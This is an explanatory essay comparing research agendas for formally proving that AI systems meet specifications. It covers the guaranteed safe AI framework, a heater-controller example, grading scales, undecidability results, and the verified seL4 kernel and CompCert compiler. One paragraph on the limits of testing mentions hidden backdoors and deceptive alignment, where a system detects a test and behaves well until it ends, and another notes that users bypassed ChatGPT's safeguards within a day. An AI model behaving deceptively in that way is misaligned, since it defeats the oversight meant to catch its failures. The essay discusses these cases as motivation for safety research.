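# Proving that AI systems meet a formal specification: the main research agendas and how to compare them

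## What it means to prove that a system meets a specification

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or machine does what a written specification requires. Engineers use it on microprocessor designs and aircraft control software. Several AI safety research groups want to extend it to AI systems capable of serious harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gathers these groups' proposals under the name guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) and describes the parts they share.

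Testing can show that a system fails, but when it finds no failures, it shows only that the inputs tried so far were harmless. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A proof covers every input, including those nobody thought to try. But the proof is about a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and much of the dispute over these agendas concerns how closely that description matches reality.

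The specification is a mathematical statement of which behaviour or effects are acceptable. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs change its environment. The verifier is the procedure that proves that the system meets the specification within that world model, or puts a bound on how far it does. The verifier's result is the guarantee.

### A heater that never passes 50 degrees

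For example, a controller might read a room's thermometer at each step and switch an electric heater on or off. The temperature rises by 1 to 3 degrees per step when the heater is on and falls by 1 to 2 degrees when it is off. The controller heats only when the reading is 46 degrees or below, and the specification is that the temperature never goes above 50 degrees.

The two ranges are the world model. Some properties can be proved without one. For example, the controller's code is enough to prove that it sends "off" whenever the reading exceeds 46, because that property only concerns inputs and outputs. Proving the specification requires a world model because the specification is about the room, and the code doesn't describe how a room warms up.

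The proof is by induction, which means showing that a statement holds at the start and that if it holds at one step, it also holds at the next.

- Assume that the room starts at 50 degrees or below.
- Suppose that at some later step the temperature is still 50 or below. If it is 46 or below, the heater is on, and the next temperature is at most 46 + 3 = 49.
- If it lies above 46, the heater is off, and the next temperature is at most 50 − 1 = 49.

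In both cases the next temperature is below 50, so the statement holds at the next step and at every step after that. This short proof covers infinitely many possible histories of the room.

The world model allows any rise between 1 and 3 degrees and assigns no probabilities within that range. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism, as distinct from randomness, and the proof must hold for every value in the range. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same approach for people, whose behaviour no readable model could predict accurately. The model lists things a person might do, and the verifier checks the specification against each of them. If a visitor may open a window at any moment and cool the room by up to 5 further degrees, the proof above still holds without changes, because it uses only the upper end of each range.

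An over-approximation is a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. It can be vague and still support a correct proof. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the agenda by one of its proponents, illustrates this with the claim that a temperature reading will stay below 50, which can be accurate without being exact. The essay uses logicians' distinction between soundness (everything the model implies is true) and completeness (everything true follows from the model), and requires only soundness. A verifier is also called sound if it never certifies a false claim.

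A less precise model can even make the proof shorter. We can replace the thermometer scale with three labels: "cold" for 46 and below, "warm" for anything above 46 up to 50, and "hot" for anything above 50. From either cold or warm, the room can go to cold or warm. No transition leads to hot, so the specification holds by inspection. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, such a coarse model is a sound abstraction when every outcome reachable by taking a real step and then applying the label is also reachable by applying the label and then taking a coarse step.

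But an overly cautious model can lead the verifier to reject a safe controller. Suppose the heater really adds 1 to 3 degrees, but an engineer models it as adding 1 to 5. The verifier will reject the controller because 46 + 5 = 51, which is over the limit, and the engineer must lower the threshold to 45 to obtain a proof. Similarly, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes to screen viruses by checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell, and acknowledges that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

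### A faulty heater and a frozen room

Suppose the heater has a fault and sometimes adds 5 degrees. The controller switches it on at 46 degrees, and the room reaches 51. The induction is still correct, but it assumes that the heater adds at most 3 degrees, which isn't true of this heater.

Now suppose the heater works perfectly, but a new programmer writes a controller that never turns it on. The proof that the room never goes above 50 degrees becomes shorter, because every step lowers the temperature. But a room that starts at 20 degrees reaches freezing point in 10 to 20 steps, and the pipes burst. The world model was accurate, but the specification lacked the lower limit its author wanted. If we add "never below 18", the new controller fails. The original one still passes from any start within the two limits, because it adds at least 1 degree whenever the room is at 46 or below.

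More careful proving would not have prevented either accident. We would need evidence about heaters to address the faulty heater, and a better account of what people want from a room to address the frozen one. These two kinds of work have little in common.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not itself establish. For the heater, it includes the two ranges, the starting temperature, the thermometer, the software that translates the controller's code into machine instructions, the chip that executes them, and the program that checks the proof. The checker is the easiest to trust. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that people could rely on proofs found by a powerful AI, even proofs far too long for anyone to follow, because they would need to understand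 only the specification and a checker of perhaps a few hundred lines. This argument addresses the worry about unreadable proofs well, but the faulty heater shows that someone must examine the world model too. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the underlying hardware.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes at length the critic Andrew Dickson, who observes that the guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered the internal correctness of its software but no part of the physical landing. He expects that guarantees about the world will only ever concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations of it". The paper replies that simplification does no harm as long as the model over-approximates, meaning that it allows everything that can happen. It adds that every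 approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Both points are right, but whether a model allows everything that can happen is a factual question about the world, which no proof inside the model can answer.

### The formal definition

An appendix to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines the parts mathematically. It starts with a set of actions A, a set of world states S and a set of observations O. Δ(X) is the set of all probability distributions over a set X, and P(X) is the set of all subsets of X.

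- A policy π takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a distribution over the next action. The heater's policy puts all its probability on "on" if the latest reading is 46 or below, and on "off" otherwise.
- A world model m is a function from S × A to P(Δ(O × S)). Given a state and an action, it returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. For "46 degrees, heater on" it returns every distribution over temperatures between 47 and 49. A model that commits to exact probabilities returns a set with one member.
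- A specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1. For the heater this can be the lowest probability, across everything the model allows, that the room never passes 50.
- A verifier V takes the policy and the world model and returns a subset of [0, 1], as its computation or estimate of ψ(π, m).

A GS AI system combines these four components, and its verifier's output must fall within a permissible set. In the heater example, the verifier returns exactly 1. A regulator willing to accept less might permit any value of 0.999 or above.

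Returning sets of distributions lets the model represent two kinds of uncertainty. Probabilities express ordinary (Bayesian) uncertainty. The model represents what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody has grounds for any particular probabilities, by including more distributions in the set.

The formal version is looser than the definition in the body of the paper. In that definition, Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification, over-approximating them where feasible, and the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk. The four mathematical objects include neither requirement. Because it uses the word "estimate", the formal version also allows verifiers that are not sound.

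A footnote appears to state a subset condition backwards. It allows a verifier that never finishes and instead gives a sequence of increasingly accurate answers, and it requires the answer at an earlier time t to be a subset of the answer at any later time t′. Under that rule the sets can't shrink, but they should be able to shrink as the answers become more accurate. For example, a verifier that answers "between 0.90 and 1" after a minute and "between 0.99 and 1" after an hour has improved, and its later answer is a subset of the earlier one.

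### Yes-or-no proofs, sound bounds and asymptotic guarantees

The induction for the heater is a yes-or-no proof: the room never passes 50, whatever happens within the model.

Often no proof exists that a system will always meet its specification, but a verifier can still bound the probability of failure. Suppose the world model is changed so that at each step the heater has a probability of at most 0.001 of a fault that adds 5 degrees. "Never above 50" is now false. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one fault is at most 100 × 0.001, or 10 per cent, so the chance of passing 50 is also at most 10 per cent. This bound is sound, meaning that the true probability in the model may be lower but is never higher. Here it is probably lower, because a fault does harm only when the room is already above 45.

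An asymptotic guarantee is a proof about the value an estimate approaches as the computer keeps running. An engineer might simulate the room many times and prove that the fraction of runs that pass 50 approaches the true probability as the number of runs grows. The engineer must first assign probabilities to the rise between 1 and 3 degrees, since a simulation has to draw a particular number. But the engineer can only do finitely many runs, and the estimate may still be wrong when they stop. If the fault occurs once in ten million steps, a thousand runs of 100 steps will very probably contain no fault, and the estimate will be zero. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that such an interim estimate may miss whole regions of behaviour, and Dalrymple and colleagues place asymptotic guarantees below sound bounds on their scale for verifiers.

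Dickson objects that advocates of GS AI mostly promise failure rates of zero, when they could deliver rough estimates at most. Sound bounds answer the logical part of this objection, because a proof that the failure rate is at most 1 per cent is weaker than a guarantee of zero failures but stronger than a rough estimate. How often anyone will manage to prove a useful bound for a complicated system is still an open question.

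### How errors in the model add up

All these guarantees hold within the model. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to turn them into a degree of belief about the real world. Suppose the specification covers n steps, and at each step the world model is wrong with probability at most ε. The model is then right at every step with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When it is, the proof applies, so the system meets its specification in the real world with at least that probability.

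The bound depends heavily on ε. Over 1,000 steps, it is about 0.37 for ε = 0.001 and about 0.999 for ε = 0.000001. If each step lasts a minute, 1,000 steps take less than 17 hours. Over a full year, the bound falls to about 0.59 even with ε = 0.000001.

The bound is pessimistic in that it counts every error as a failure, though many do no harm. For example, a heater that adds 5 degrees to a room at 20 contradicts the model, but the room still meets the specification. The bound can also be too high, because multiplying the factors requires that ε limit the chance of an error at each step given that none has occurred before. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the safe bound is 1 − nε, which is zero in the case that gave 0.37.

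The harder difficulty is finding a value for ε, which no proof supplies. An engineer who watched the heater for about three million steps without seeing its world model fail could claim, with 95 per cent confidence, an error rate below one in a million, but only for conditions like those already observed. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that powerful AI is likely to create situations without precedent. They suggest giving guarantees over shorter periods, which reduces n, and monitoring the system while it runs. A recorded rise of 5 degrees would prove the heater's world model wrong. At 30 degrees there would still be time to shut the heater down, but at 46 the rise itself would violate the specification.

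### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics hold that proving a system meets a specification is mathematically impossible, and they usually cite Rice (1953), *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. Rice showed that no general method can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property depends only on what programs compute and some programs have it while others do not.

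No algorithm can correctly determine, for every heater controller, whether it ever sends "on" at a reading above 46. If one could, it could also be used to determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do. We would write a controller that first runs the program to the end and then sends "on" regardless of the reading. This controller breaks the rule if the program finishes and never sends anything if the program runs forever, so determining whether the controller breaks the rule would also determine whether the program finishes.

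*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that any non-trivial alignment property of a sufficiently general AI is undecidable. The paper correctly notes that Rice's theorem covers only input-output behaviour, not properties of a program's description, such as having at most 100 states. But undecidability applies to a whole class of programs, so a particular program written with a proof in mind may still have one. Rice made this qualification himself: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The paper also invokes Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. This too leaves room for proofs about particular programs.

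Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the theorem and argue that developers should build systems from components and operations already proved to have the desired property, so that every system built this way also has it. They also describe a filter that replaces any output that fails a test with a harmless one. For the heater, the filter would turn every "on" above 46 into "off". Any controller would then obey the rule, provided that it always answers, which is why Melo and colleagues insist on machines that halt. They admit that the main practical difficulty then becomes writing the test.

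Even where an answer is computable in principle, computing it may take too long. A controller that reads an 8-bit thermometer has 256 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. With 1,000 bits of input, the number of cases has more than 300 digits. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects results of this kind, including a proof that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids enormous running times in the worst case. He concludes that no general procedure is likely to certify alignment across open-ended conditions, but grants that these are worst-case results and that restricted systems may be easy to verify. The heater is one such system. Its room is closed, the proof tracks one number and has two cases, and the designer chose the threshold of 46 so that 46 + 3 would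 stay below 50.

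## Three scales for grading such proofs

Unlike the heater's designer, researchers who want to verify more capable systems usually have to accept a weakness, such as a world model that nobody fully understands or a verifier that gives only estimates. Dalrymple and colleagues offer one scale for world models, one for specifications and one for verifiers, so that readers can see where a proposal is strong or weak.

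### Who wrote the paper

The paper has seventeen authors and appeared in May 2024, with a revision in July. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and Joar Skalse of Oxford University led the drafting. The other core authors were Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Sanjit Seshia, Steve Omohundro and Christian Szegedy. In the acknowledgements, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple thank the UK AI Safety Institute for hosting the Bletchley summit, where they learned how similar their agendas were.

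The paper names seven publications as central examples of GS AI:

- Szegedy's plan (2020) to train AI systems to translate mathematics from ordinary language into formal language and prove it
- Jeannette Wing's article on trustworthy AI (2021)
- the principles for verified AI by Seshia and two co-authors (2022)
- Russell's work on provably beneficial AI (2022)
- Tegmark and Omohundro's paper on provably safe systems (2023)
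- Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme (2024)
- Bengio's proposal for a "cautious scientist" AI (2024)

At least one author of each publication also signed the 2024 paper, so the people who designed the scales were grading their own proposals. They trace the three-part design to the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961. They don't agree on everything, and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* says that it does not speak for all the co-authors.

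### Why the authors do not rely on testing alone

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that tests can produce numerical estimates. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is a little generous, because 95 per cent confidence would take about three million miles, just as the heater took about three million steps. The larger problem is again that the result applies only to conditions like those in the test. Once other drivers are used to autonomous cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the old figure may then be wrong.

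Engineers can learn more from tests by adding some theory. For example, a fault tree shows how component failures combine into a failure of the whole system. If two components each fail at most once in n uses, and do so independently, both fail together at most once in n² uses. By this calculation, a camera and a laser scanner that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 would both miss the same pedestrian once in a million. But fog affects both, so their failures aren't fully independent and the real rate is higher.

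Some failures are very hard to find by testing. Someone may have trained in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers, and cryptography can make that input extremely hard to discover. Attackers may also be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. Finally, a system may detect that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over, which is a form of deceptive alignment. More tests of the same kind don't help then, because the system passes them all. This last case is the best argument for proof, because a proof holds whether or not the system can detect a test.

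Dalrymple and colleagues also appeal to the history of engineering. About 25 per cent of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. This comparison supports theory in general more than formal proof. Bridge engineers calculate loads and add safety margins, but they also test materials and inspect finished bridges. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise allow developers to combine empirical and theoretical arguments. They expect tests to become inadequate from about ASL-3, the third of the AI Safety Levels that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2023. ASL-3 covers systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomy.

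Specifications and verification tools could also save work, because they could serve many AI systems once they exist, whereas a developer has to repeat a thorough set of tests for each new system. They are likely to save less work if each new system can affect parts of the world that the old world model left out.

### The levels

The scales have different lengths, so a 5 on one does not correspond to a 5 on another.

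| Level | World model (W) | Specification (S) | Verifier (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | A pool of human judges evaluates the system | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, which people can compare with their own | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
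| 3 | Causal models that human experts audit in full | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Tests that fill a template at random |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Logical rules in which neural networks supply the meaning of some terms | Black-box fuzzing |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | White-box fuzzing |
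| 6 | – | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Level 6 combined with white-box fuzzing |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7 with a known measure of what remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | Sound bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is 0 |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9 with a proof that people can read and check |

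At W2, a machine learning system generates many possible causal models, each with a probability. For the temperature of a room, it might propose one model in which only the heater matters and another in which sunlight matters too. Engineers may not be able to read all the models, but they can check whether the system gives a reasonable probability to a textbook model of heat flow. At W3, experts would have to examine every model that the verifier relies on.

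W4 requires a proof from physics. Someone would have to start with the heater's power, the volume of air and the laws of heat, and prove that the temperature always rises by 1 to 3 degrees per step. Dalrymple and colleagues call this approach very ambitious because it needs immense computation. They suggest building such models in layers, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as a collection of molecules and a molecule as a collection of atoms. Physics is unfinished, but they consider the best current theories completely accurate in certain domains. The specification would therefore also have to require the system to stay within those domains.

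W5 has no world model. The specification has to be true in every possible world, so it can't depend on how a particular room behaves. The rule that the controller never sends "on" when the reading is above 46 qualifies.

All specifications must have an upper limit. This is meant to let a system satisfy its specification completely, so that it is under no pressure to keep optimising. "Keep the room below 50 degrees" has such a limit, but "make the room as comfortable as possible" has one only if someone sets a maximum comfort score.

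S4 and S5 deal with concepts that are hard to define. Suppose the heater must stay off whenever a child is alone in the room. At S4, an engineer writes the rule in logic, and a neural network decides from a camera image whether a child is alone. A proof then shows only that the heater stays off when the network reports that a child is alone. At S5, an AI system builds a definition of "a child is alone" from smaller parts, such as a person's height and the number of people present, and humans check every part.

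The first few verifier levels are familiar kinds of testing. Fuzzing runs a program on many automatically generated inputs and uses the program's responses to choose new inputs that may make it fail. Black-box fuzzing uses only the program's inputs and outputs, while white-box fuzzing also uses its internal states.

To illustrate the higher levels, take a controller that reads two 8-bit thermometers and so has 65,536 possible inputs.

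- At V6, a tool samples inputs in such a way that it would eventually try all of them. When it stops, nobody knows how much it has missed.
- At V7, it also looks for likely trouble first, for example by trying readings near the threshold of 46.
- At V8, it can report its progress. After 50,000 different inputs, 15,536 remain, or about 24 per cent.
- At V9, the verifier gives an upper bound on the probability of failure. If every input is equally likely and all 50,000 have passed, this probability is at most 24 per cent, because the controller can fail only on an input the tool hasn't tried.
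- At V10, people can follow the whole proof, as they can with the two-case induction for the heater.

In this example, the step from V8 to V9 assumes that all inputs are equally likely. If the remaining 24 per cent of inputs include the most common readings, the true probability of failure could be much higher. The verifier needs a world model that gives the probability of each input.

V8 would also be hard to reach for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, the number of possible 100-piece prompts has 470 digits. A tool could try only a tiny fraction of these one at a time, so it would have to prove that large groups of prompts lead to similar behaviour.

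### How the scales rank approaches

Dalrymple and colleagues order the approaches on each scale by how much safety they would provide if implemented successfully. The ordering ignores the chance of success, the cost and the time needed. S7 is at the top of the specification scale, although nobody knows how to write down everything that people might want. It ranks above S3, the level at which engineers routinely work when they design automatic controllers.

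Two of the paper's eight example problems show the effect of this rule. In one, an AI system translates programs from C into Rust, and the specification requires that both versions do the same thing and that the new one avoids certain kinds of security flaw. In the other, a "climate agent" proposes geoengineering schemes, and the specification requires a stable climate and a healthy ecosystem. The paper doesn't assign a level to either example, but the first specification seems to fit S3, and formally defining a healthy ecosystem would probably require S6. The climate agent would therefore rank higher on the S scale, even though the code translator is much closer to existing technology.

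Someone dividing a research budget also needs to know each method's chance of success. Suppose one method would reduce the risk of a disaster by 90 per cent but has a 1 per cent chance of being ready in time, while another would reduce the risk by 20 per cent and has an 80 per cent chance. The expected reduction is 0.9 per cent for the first method and 16 per cent for the second. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" recommends a portfolio that ranges from cheap tests to the most ambitious proofs, rather than funding only the top levels, because nobody knows when AI systems will reach each level of danger.

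*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does set a minimum verifier level of V8 for strong guarantees. Ad hoc tests, standard evaluations and automated red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) all fall below this level. The paper's diagrams of all three scales colour approaches green if they belong to GS AI, yellow if they might qualify, and red if they fail to provide a high-assurance quantitative guarantee.

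The minimum doesn't match the paper's definition of GS AI, which accepts asymptotic guarantees. V6 and V7 offer only asymptotic coverage, so a system could meet the definition at V6 while lacking what the paper calls a strong guarantee.

### Where the definitions conflict

Neither W0 nor W5 has a world model. At W0 the designers rely on unwritten assumptions about the world, while at W5 the proof needs no assumptions about it. W5 is a strange top level, because the easiest way to reach it is to promise less. The rule about the "on" signal reaches W5. The rule that the room never passes 50 degrees is more useful, but it gets a lower grade because in some possible world the house catches fire.

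Elsewhere in the paper, Dalrymple and colleagues use W5 in ways that contradict its definition. They write that building a world model by hand would produce one at W4 or W5, although W5 has no world model. They also suggest that engineers may want to model a system's sensors at W5. W4 doesn't naturally fit hand-built models either. If engineers write a model of an aeroplane and experts audit it, the model meets the definition of W3. It reaches W4 only if someone proves that it follows soundly from physical law.

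One of the example problems, replacing old software with verified software, has a similar fault. Its "world model" is a procedure that works out from the old code what the software should do, and the result of that procedure would be a specification. None of the eight examples has a separately named verifier, so a reader practising the V scale on them has to guess.

V6 and V7 are almost identical. Both combine the white-box fuzzing of V5 with a guarantee that the search would eventually cover every input. The only clear addition in V7 is that the search starts where problems are most likely.

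V10 is above V9 because people can read the proof. But according to a footnote to V10, V9 is enough for formal proofs, since people need to understand only the short program that checks them. If that is right, V10 makes the result no more certain, which is a problem for a scale meant to rank approaches by safety. A readable proof can still be useful, because someone who reads the heater's proof will notice that it depends on the limit of 3 degrees and may ask how anyone knows that limit. Asking could reveal a mistake in the world model that the proof checker would not detect.

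### What the specification scale measures

The S scale combines three questions. S3 and S6 differ in how much the specification covers. S5 is partly about who writes it, since AI drafts the parts and people audit them. S2 and S4 are about its form, which is ordinary language at S2 and a mixture of logic and neural networks at S4.

A higher level on the S scale is not always more reliable. A hand-written S3 rule such as "never above 50 degrees" has an exact meaning, while the meaning of "a child is alone" at S4 depends on a neural network that may misread the image. S4 can rank above S3 only because it can express concerns that are hard to write by hand, and this ranking reflects a decision that wider coverage is worth the loss of precision. The S scale therefore depends partly on a judgement about what a specification should contain.

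However, the scale does not capture important differences in content. The specification that allowed the room to freeze is at S3, and it stays at S3 after someone adds "never below 18 degrees". A DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens would probably also need only an S3 specification, although it could prevent far more harm than a heater controller.

The July 2024 revision kept the contradictions described above, but it added an appendix with a formal definition of harm, which the previous version didn't have. The definition uses a causal model, which describes what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the model also includes a default utility, which represents what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if it meets two conditions:

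- The utility of the actual outcome is below the default.
- The action caused this outcome in place of a better one that would have followed from a different action.

Suppose a controller leaves the heater off and the room settles at 12 degrees, with a utility of 0.3. If it had switched the heater on, the room would have reached 20 degrees, with a utility of 0.8. The controller caused harm if the default utility is 0.5, but not if it is 0.2. The S level would be the same for both defaults, and a verifier could produce an equally strong proof for either. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition only a starting point and acknowledge that it would be challenging to use in a complex world model. The choice of default would be part of that challenge, because it depends on what people are entitled to expect.

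One online commenter thought the scales could help compare agendas that try to prove that a system meets a specification, but objected that the paper makes no claims about what the specification entails or how different combinations of levels can fail. The first objection is slightly too strong, because the paper does require the specification to reflect society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation, and the S scale ranks wider coverage higher. But an engineer could not work out from either of these that the specification needs a lower temperature limit.

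The second objection is harder to answer. Suppose an engineer proves the heater safe with a V10 proof, but takes the 3-degree limit from a W1 simulator trained only on heaters in good condition. Anyone can read and check the proof, but the room can still pass 50 degrees if the heater develops a fault. The paper also allows a single system to mix levels, with strong models of its machinery and weaker models of the people around it, but doesn't explain how to grade the system as a whole.

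## Verified operating systems and compilers: what the proofs left out

Engineers have completed large proofs about software that people use. Two of the best documented concern seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C. Testers and users have since found faults in both systems, mostly in parts that the proofs assumed were correct.

### The seL4 theorems

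An operating system's kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so one mistake in it can bring down every program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers moved almost everything, including nearly all device drivers, out of the kernel and into ordinary programs. In 2009 the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, the readable form of a processor's instructions. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed was the first proof that a complete general-purpose kernel meets its specification.

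The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel:

- The abstract specification gives the effect of every request that a program can make to the kernel.
- The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures. A tool generated it from a prototype that the team wrote in the language Haskell.
- The C code is the kernel that people compile and run.

Each description refines the one above it, meaning that for every step the lower one can take, the upper one allows a corresponding step after which the two still match. By induction, as with the heater, the C code never does anything the abstract specification rules out.

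The scheduler, which decides which program runs next, shows how much a specification can leave open. The abstract specification lets it pick any program that is ready to run, or leave the processor idle. A scheduler that always left the processor idle would satisfy this rule. The executable specification adds the requirement that higher-priority programs run first and programs of the same priority take turns.

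Klein and colleagues assumed almost nothing about the programs that run on the kernel. In their model, a program may change the memory it can access in any way, so the theorem covers faulty and malicious programs too. It implies that no request can crash the kernel, put it in an endless loop or subvert it with malformed data, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes later proofs that added security properties. Integrity means that a program cannot change data without authorisation, and confidentiality means that it cannot learn other programs' information without authorisation. Both depend on the system's configuration. If an engineer gives one program write access to another's memory, the integrity theorem doesn't protect the second program from the first.

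Refinement alone doesn't guarantee confidentiality. Suppose the specification lets the kernel choose which of two programs to run, and the C code makes that choice depend on a secret. The code still refines the specification, but anyone who sees which program ran learns something about the secret. A proof of confidentiality has to rule out such choices.

Each family of processors also needs its own proofs. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026. In June, it proved functional correctness on RISC-V processors for a version of seL4 that supports mixed-criticality systems, in which vital and less important tasks share a processor. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the proofs still apply only to a single processor core.

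### Twenty person-years of proof

Klein and colleagues spent about 20 person-years on the proof of the seL4 kernel, 9 on general tools and 11 on work specific to seL4. Designing and programming the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof ran to 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages, and covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. It left out the other 1,200 lines, which start the kernel up.

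The team expected the proof for a similar kernel to take only 6 person-years, now that the tools existed. They said this compared well with the $87 million it would take, by a rule of thumb, to certify seL4 to a high grade of the Common Criteria, a security standard.

Student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects before the team began proving that the C code matched the executable specification. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were simple slips, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. For example, the interrupt controller returns the value 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but one part of the code checked for zero.

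Changes to the kernel can take a lot of work. One new system call took a day to design and write, and re-verifying the kernel took less than a week. But a new kind of access right, which changed less than 5 per cent of the code, took about a person-year because it broke properties that the rest of the proof relied on.

Heiser writes that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A specification ten times as long would then take a hundred times the effort, or about 1,100 person-years at the rate of the seL4-specific work. Splitting it into ten equal and independent parts would cut that to 110 person-years, but a minimal kernel doesn't split well because its functions depend heavily on one another.

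*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reports considerable disagreement about whether such proofs are practical beyond a few expensive, life-critical projects. AI may change the cost of these proofs. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents generated about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof code.

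### A crash in a verified kernel

The 2009 seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware were correct. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) presented a way to drop the assumption about the compiler by checking its output. The tools take the machine code that the compiler produced for seL4 and prove that it behaves as the C code should.

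The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what remains in the trusted base. It includes:

- about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, with similar amounts on others
- the start-up code
- the management of the processor's caches, which hold copies of recently used data
- any device that can write to memory without going through the processor

A network card of the last kind could overwrite the kernel, so its driver needs a proof of its own.

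One of these assumptions failed in a way that users could exploit. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) fixes a critical bug present in every earlier version, including verified configurations for 32-bit Arm processors. When a program requested cache maintenance on a piece of memory, the kernel did not check whether that memory was still mapped, that is, still had an address the processor could use. If it was not, the processor raised a fault inside the kernel and the system crashed. To trigger the crash, a program needed certain access rights that some common frameworks for building on seL4 don't grant.

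The proof didn't require the missing check because, in its model, cache operations have no effect on the kernel. Klein and colleagues had written in 2009 that this assumption held only if the kernel used the operations correctly. In March 2026 Heiser still wrote that the verification implies freedom from crashes, though he also noted that users must trust the proof's assumptions. Both of his statements are accurate, but a user who remembered only the first would have been surprised in July.

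The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional defects in verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code. The first result is less impressive than it looks, because a defect counts only if it contradicts the theorem, which can't happen if the theorem is correct. The cache crash, for example, doesn't count. Comparing the verified and unverified code is more informative, since the same people wrote both and used them in the same products.

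A later seL4 release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of unproved code in verified configurations. The seL4 Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic in *seL4 News* for reporting a number of the issues that the release fixed.

### CompCert and six years of computer time

The seL4 team checks a compiler's translation of one program. The computer scientist Xavier Leroy instead proved a theorem about every program that his optimising C compiler, CompCert, accepts. If the program has a defined meaning, the compiled assembly behaves as that meaning allows. The theorem doesn't apply to a program that reads past the end of an array, because the C standard gives such a program no meaning.

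CompCert and its proof run to more than 100,000 lines in Coq, a proof assistant that helps people write proofs and checks them. The trusted base includes Coq, the mathematical definitions of C and of the processor's instructions, and the code that reads the C file and prints the assembly file.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers. They wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, then compiled each program with different compilers and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had probably made a mistake. This works only if the program has a single correct output, so Csmith avoids everything that the C standard leaves undefined or unspecified.

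"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 bugs from three years of testing. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. CompCert's bugs came from code its proof didn't cover and from an inaccurate assumption in the proof. Some were in the unverified front end, which handled C's rules for converting between types of number. Others arose because the proof relied on a model of the PowerPC processor that placed no limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, although the real instruction has only 16 bits for it.

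Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle of every other compiler, where optimisations take place, but none in that part of CompCert. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, they could no longer make CompCert's development version produce wrong code. This is good evidence for proof, because the testers were independent and their tool, Csmith, had found bugs in every other compiler. But the evidence covers only part of the language. *Paper Reading* (2022), a summary of the study, reports that Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, recursion or function pointers.

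### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

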